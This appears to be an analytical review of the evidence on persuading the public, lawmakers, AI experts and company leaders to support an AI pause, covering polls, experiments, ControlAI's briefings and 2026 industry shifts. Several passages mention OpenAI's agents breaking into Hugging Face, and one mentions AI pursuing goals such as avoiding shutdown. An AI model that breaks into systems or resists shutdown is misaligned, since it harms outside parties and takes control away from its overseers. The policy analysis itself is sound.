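People who valued US leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, but they were also more likely to choose every other arrangement. So wanting America to lead doesn't rule out trusting an international body. By contrast, the estimated odds of preferring the US government to a multinational partnership were about five times as high for people with the highest level of concern about China as for those with the lowest. Sargent and colleagues conclude that tensions with China may need to ease before Americans accept oversight by foreign institutions. They didn't ask about a pause or say whether China would belong to the partnership.

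The usual reply to the objection is that China could agree to stop too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and that this becomes more likely as they come to see losing control as more damaging. It adds that greater public concern doesn't necessarily change policy. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, so campaigners can at least reply that the Chinese public isn't opposed to regulation. Researchers don't seem to have tested either reply in an experiment. Conservative men in the Engagious focus groups supported a binding agreement, but that doesn't show that the proposal changed anyone's mind.

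### "We would lose the benefits"

There is evidence from both polls and experiments on the objection that a pause would mean losing AI's benefits. Most Americans expect AI to bring medical breakthroughs, and prospect theory predicts that people who see a pause as a certain loss of those benefits will be more willing to gamble on continuing development.

The optimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment reduced support for intervention by only 2.6 points, and Brodeur and colleagues' positive text had no significant effect on support for regulation. But participants read each text only once, and neither text mentioned a pause. In the Engagious dial tests, listeners found the optimistic script unconvincing.

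The best test of an opposing argument comes from Battiston and colleagues, whose balanced statement added the promise of growth to the warning about jobs. It raised support for intervention by 2.7 points less than the warning alone did, a difference about as large as its margin of error. So acknowledging the benefits may have weakened the warning, but didn't cancel its effect. Intervention could include retraining or subsidies, which don't delay AI's benefits as a pause would, so the result may not apply to a pause.

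### "It's science fiction"

Few people give this as their reason for rejecting a warning of extinction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the written explanations of 342 Americans who disagreed with the statement that year. Each explanation could count towards several reasons.

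| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear is science fiction | 3% |

The 3% is about ten people. It could understate how often films make the danger seem unreal, because many who said AI won't cause extinction didn't explain why. People may also not know what formed their opinion. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war made it easy for respondents to say that other problems matter more, and some of them might still have supported rules for AI. Younger people gave that reason more often than older people (43% compared with 28%), and many mentioned climate change.

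These answers predate the 2026 incidents, which may have weakened the claim that AI isn't a threat yet. Films can also make the danger easier to imagine. Ron Theusch, a truck driver interviewed by the Los Angeles Times about the AP-NORC poll, brought up *Terminator* and said people relate to it. He also said he couldn't do anything to control where AI was heading. Researchers who study fear appeals would expect this problem.

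Public speakers emphasize this objection more than survey respondents do. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers argue about AI risk, describes two speakers who attributed people's fear to fiction and culture. These examples are evidence that people make the argument, but they don't show whether it persuades anyone.

Campaigners have tried admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction and then describing the Hugging Face break-in. Focus groups responded well when Engagious did this, but the script had changed in other ways too, so the reply may not explain the response. A randomised test could give everyone the same warning and the science-fiction objection, then describe the break-in to only half of them.

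### "The companies gain from the fear"

When the head of an AI company warns about AI, critics can say the warning is meant to advertise how powerful the company's product is, or to bring about rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. No experiment seems to have measured how much this accusation reduces the effect of a warning. Polls show that few people trust AI companies to put safety first, but distrust could lead people either to dismiss the warning or to want the company regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relationship between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI.

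General research on persuasion suggests that a speaker's apparent interests affect how persuasive they are. In a 1966 experiment, Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less. The head of an AI company who asks for slower development could also be more persuasive if listeners think it will cost the company money. If they think it will hurt rivals more, an accusation of self-interest becomes plausible.

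A message from a distrusted source may become more persuasive over time, as people forget why they discounted it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Kumkale and Albarracín's 2004 meta-analysis found it mainly when the message was strong and people learned about the source afterwards. The effect is therefore less likely when a famous executive's name is in the headline.

There is little evidence that citing people with less to gain is an effective reply. In Grace and Young's surveys, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk. One reader pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of extinction. The average participant had started at 24%, so the experts may have sounded reassuring. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, attributing a text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.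 Neither study compared an independent expert with a company head, or had an opponent question the speaker's motives first.

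## What moves legislators, officials, experts and company leaders?

In experiments on other issues, politicians have responded to practical evidence and to voters who contacted them about a particular bill. AI experts seem hard to persuade with a short text. Several company leaders changed their public position on the pace of AI in 2026, but we can't yet say how much of that was due to persuasion.

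### What they stand to lose

Survey respondents can change their answers without consequences, but a senator who has voted for data-centre subsidies would have to explain a change of mind to colleagues, donors and voters. Experts may have built a career on a particular view of how AI works, and they know enough to find the weak step in a short argument. Company leaders have to think about what rivals will do if their own company slows down alone.

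Officials have to carry out the government's decisions, so they ask who would inspect the data centres and what would happen if a company refused. A minister can agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still oppose a ban, because the public would blame the minister if the ban failed.

Wording affects the decisions of experienced politicians too. Sheffer and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' choices between risky options depended strongly on whether the researchers described the outcomes as gains or losses. They also had a stronger preference than other citizens for whichever option the researchers presented as the status quo. In most countries the status quo is continued AI development, so this preference would help opponents of a pause.

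### Do politicians respond to evidence?

Hjort and colleagues (2021) told a random group of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But the policy was cheap, raised money and threatened nobody, and a mayor could introduce it alone. A legislator who learns about the dangers of frontier AI has no policy that is as easy to adopt.

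Evidence had less effect in a Danish study on an ideologically disputed topic. Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 politicians to interpret figures on the performance of public and private services. The politicians misread the figures more often when the correct answer conflicted with their prior views, and giving them more evidence increased the influence of those views.

AI policy hasn't yet divided the American parties as taxes and privatisation have, so legislators may still give a briefing on AI a fair hearing. If the issue becomes partisan, the Danish result suggests that longer briefings won't help.

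### Do they know what voters want?

Broockman and Skovron (2018) surveyed 3,765 American state politicians and found that those in both parties, especially Republicans, overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. If the same bias applies to AI, legislators will underestimate how many voters want regulation, but no study seems to have measured this.

Correcting such mistakes can affect votes. In 2008 Butler and Nickerson polled more than 10,000 New Mexico residents about a spending proposal, then sent a random half of the state's 70 House members the results for their own districts. Those members were more likely to vote as their districts wanted. In Michigan, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomised which legislators received calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it.

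Kalla and Porter (2021) had much less success when they invited 2,346 legislators to use a website showing constituents' opinions on many issues. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging those opinions afterwards. The New Mexico legislators had received one result about a vote they were about to take, which may be why it influenced them.

A campaigner could sway a legislator more with a district poll on a pending AI bill than with a national poll on AI. But even if the poll shows that most constituents want a slowdown, the legislator may know that few of them will base their vote on the issue.

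### Briefing British parliamentarians

The best-documented attempt to persuade legislators about AI is by ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI staff member García Martínez, describes more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, and parliamentarians themselves attended 126 of them. By the end, more than 100 members of the British and devolved parliaments had signed the group's statement.

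That count had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. About three full-time staff had done the work, starting with no contacts in Parliament. The post reports that 48.5% of politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting. It acknowledges a conflict of interest, since its writers belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

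These are impressive numbers for a small group, but they don't measure how many minds the briefings changed. Politicians who accept an invitation to discuss superintelligence are probably more worried about it than those who decline. Some may already have agreed with the statement. If 48.5% of 160 meetings produced a signature, that would account for about 78 of the 125 names, so many of the others presumably signed without a meeting.

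Legislators who sign a campaign's pledge may already have supported its cause. The People's Pledge, a British campaign for a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year from March 2011. But many Conservative MPs had long wanted a referendum, and lgonza notes that 61% of the public supported one before the campaign began.

The ControlAI statement that politicians signed calls for Britain to introduce binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems, but not for a pause or a ban. It says that superintelligent systems would compromise security, and that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk from AI a global priority. Staffers and MPs had warned García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but politicians did. The sentence with that word reports what experts have said, so a politician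 could sign it without personally expecting a catastrophe.

García Martínez thinks endorsements spread through Parliament. The first ten were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce colleagues. This is plausible, because experiments by Zelizer (2019) in an American state legislature found that positions spread from legislators who had received policy briefings to their colleagues. But the published totals don't show signatures accelerating. ControlAI passed 100 in about a year, or roughly eight a month, and then added at most 25 in the next five months. In late July, Fortune (2026) still put the total at "more than 125".

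She also found that a politician's background, such as training in computer science or experience of environmental policy, affected how a meeting went more than their party did. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical steps earlier, which is consistent with the research on fear appeals.

ControlAI could test its briefings by inviting a random half of the 650 MPs now and the rest six months later. If 5% of MPs would sign without an invitation, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 6 percentage points. MPs still waiting for an invitation might sign after talking to invited colleagues, which would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

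A stronger demand has since won support from fewer parliamentarians. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill banning superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), whereas 93 had signed the milder statement by May. The campaign for the ban had less time, so the comparison doesn't prove that the stronger demand put people off.

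Ministers would have to carry out a ban, but they have rarely met ControlAI. lgonza reports that official records list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI mainly approached backbenchers, so these figures don't measure how hard it tried to reach ministers. But they do mean that the campaign's success in Parliament is weak evidence about whether it could persuade the government.

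### Four readings for AI experts

Field (2025) seems to have run the only randomised experiment on persuading AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part, mostly academic researchers. They rated nine statements about AI, read a short text, then rated the statements again.

| Reading | Content |
|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, *Myths and Moonshine* | A leading AI researcher's concerns about controlling advanced AI |
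| Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* | A warning mainly about other technologies |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, *Situational Awareness* | A vivid account of rapid progress in the near future |
| A WIRED article | A baseline about AI that didn't mention extinction |

Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing.

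The experiment was too small to show that experts can't be persuaded. Only 87 participants continued past the reading, about 22 per text. Even if their earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the margin of error on the difference between two texts would be about 0.45 points on the five-point scale, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations. That is larger than the average effect of fear appeals in health research. People who disliked a text may also have been more likely to drop out.

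Before reading anything, 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstated such risks. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. Quoting only the 77% would exaggerate how worried the experts were.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research on AI safety. Only 21% of the sample were familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Those who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation. The link may also arise partly because worried people read more about safety, and the sample included safety researchers,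 who were both worried and familiar with the terms.

Longer discussion hasn't produced much agreement either. In a 2023 project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants debated AI risk for eight weeks. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

### Where the experts part ways

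*Why They Disagree* (December 2025, revised September 2026) examines which steps in an argument divide optimists from pessimists. The researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast and sort their premises by type. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled the others.

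| Type of premise, in arguments about existential risk | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The rest concerned definitions. Causes and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the root disagreements but less than 40% of the premises. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

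If this is right, reminding a sceptical expert how terrible extinction would be doesn't address the point of disagreement. An experiment on whether safety methods still work as models become more capable would be more relevant. But podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the study used language models to try to infer them. Human reviewers approved nearly all of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but that check doesn't validate the later step of identifying disagreements. The study also examined what people say in public, which may differ from what would change their minds.

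In an older survey, voters were also significantly more likely than experts to favor slowing or pausing AI progress. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 120 people who had published machine-learning papers and 400 US voters to choose between accelerating progress, maintaining its rate, slowing it, and pausing it indefinitely (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). More than half of each group wanted international bodies, rather than companies or national governments, to manage the risks.

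The researchers emailed 8,000 experts and offered each a $50 gift card, but only 1.5% took part. After weighting, the voter sample was about as precise as a random sample of 140, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points. The survey also predates the events that led company leaders to discuss slowing down.

### How company leaders changed position in 2026

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
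| 28 July | 1,171 employees ask for the means to slow automated AI research |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its share prospectus |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a training delay and proposes a legal waiting period |

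Amodei's September essay got an unusually friendly reception from his competitors. Altman said pacing had been a primary subject of discussion inside OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). The news agency ANI reported that Altman also promised to give outside evaluators the same access Anthropic had offered.

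Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less receptive, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said at Davos in January that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, which commits him to little until the others agree.

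On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Meta signed even though Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown, so signing isn't evidence that a company supports one.

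By 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They wanted companies to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). They also wanted shared standards so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind. The next day, Amazon released a large new AI model that anyone can download and modify.

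### Incidents, arguments or self-interest?

The timing supports the idea that incidents changed leaders' minds. OpenAI paused some training within weeks of learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and before Amodei's essay. But incidents can't be the whole explanation. Meta also reported an incident with its own models, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, yet Zuckerberg reached a different conclusion. And Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused Anthropic's training delay.

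Amodei wrote in September that the first of two things that convinced him was how fast AI had advanced since roughly that summer. Company heads can see such evidence before the public does. In November, the evaluator METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. But company heads have reasons to give a flattering account of what changed their minds.

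Amodei had worked on AI's risks since 2016, long before he called for a slowdown, so arguments about the danger don't explain the timing on their own. They may instead have shaped how he interpreted new evidence. His employees were also making these arguments. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September that employees at AI companies were generally more worried the more senior they were.

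Employees can influence companies by choosing where to work. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become more interested in the practices. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about those practices.

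Critics suspect a commercial motive. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and that it kept releasing products in the meantime. The prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but says nobody outside the company can check the dates. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but an index was adding them that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

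Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. He may want rules that restrain his rivals, or he may think a longer wait would hurt Anthropic too much unless rivals had to wait too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the danger is real and 14 days is hopelessly inadequate, which is the opposite of Tech Trenches' complaint.

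Leaders could also be trying to avoid stricter laws. A voluntary accord lets politicians say they have acted, and companies that ask for moderate rules may hope to prevent the Sanders and Casar bill from passing.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Incidents | Internal plans changed soon after a company's own incident, before outsiders demanded anything |
| Arguments | Leaders changed position without a new incident and can identify the step that convinced them |
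| Commercial or regulatory interest | Companies lobby privately against rules they praise in public, or drop their support when the rules would cost them more than rivals |

The explanations can all be partly true. If a company made a long delay that no rival matched, and outsiders could confirm it, that would be good evidence against pure self-interest. Dated emails, board minutes and training schedules would be more informative than essays. Congress may obtain some of these records, because Democrats have promised many investigations of AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

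### What officials treat as practicable

Officials' decisions to adopt or reject demands partly show which ones they consider workable. By early December 2026, they had mostly accepted voluntary oversight and talks, and neither the American nor the British bill to ban superintelligence had government backing.

A ban needs a rule for which systems it covers. The American House bill covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies can count operations before training begins, and the European Union already uses the same number to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, which is presumably why the bill lets officials adjust the threshold each year.

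The British bill instead defines superintelligence by its ability to make human authorities ineffective and so seriously damage national security, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition matches the danger more closely, but an inspector can't test the ability of a system that doesn't exist yet. The bill therefore also covers "precursors", which regulators would have to define.

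A pause also needs a condition for ending it. Under the House bill, the pause would last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Officials could check that condition, but it measures the department's progress rather than the safety of AI. Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, or end it with weak rules by rushing the department's work.

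Even Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to verify, let alone a treaty. The company agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. Outside evaluators with similar access could check whether other companies had stopped, but not a hidden project in another country.

That is one reason officials care about reciprocity with China. Both bills would require governments to seek a global treaty. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, agrees that a national law wouldn't stop another country from building superintelligence, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. According to Axios, the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, but neither is a commitment to slow down.

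It isn't clear that a better-specified pause would win officials over. The British government said a ban wasn't the right approach and also rejected a much narrower emergency power to switch off AI models. The Standard reports that a US executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release, so the administration objects even to binding rules that fall short of a pause. No one seems to have run an experiment in which officials choose between pauses that differ in their trigger, inspections, terms for China and end condition.

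The Jakarta Post argues that governments will accept more economic cost once they treat AI as a national security matter, which they have begun to do. Mynet reports that the Hugging Face incident raised concern among legislators.

Legislators also protect their own powers. Lau and colleagues report that after the November elections, some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would have taken work from their committees. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause at the top of the Democratic agenda. From January, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. Even if every Democrat voted for a pause, supporters would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, who opposes slowing AI, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.
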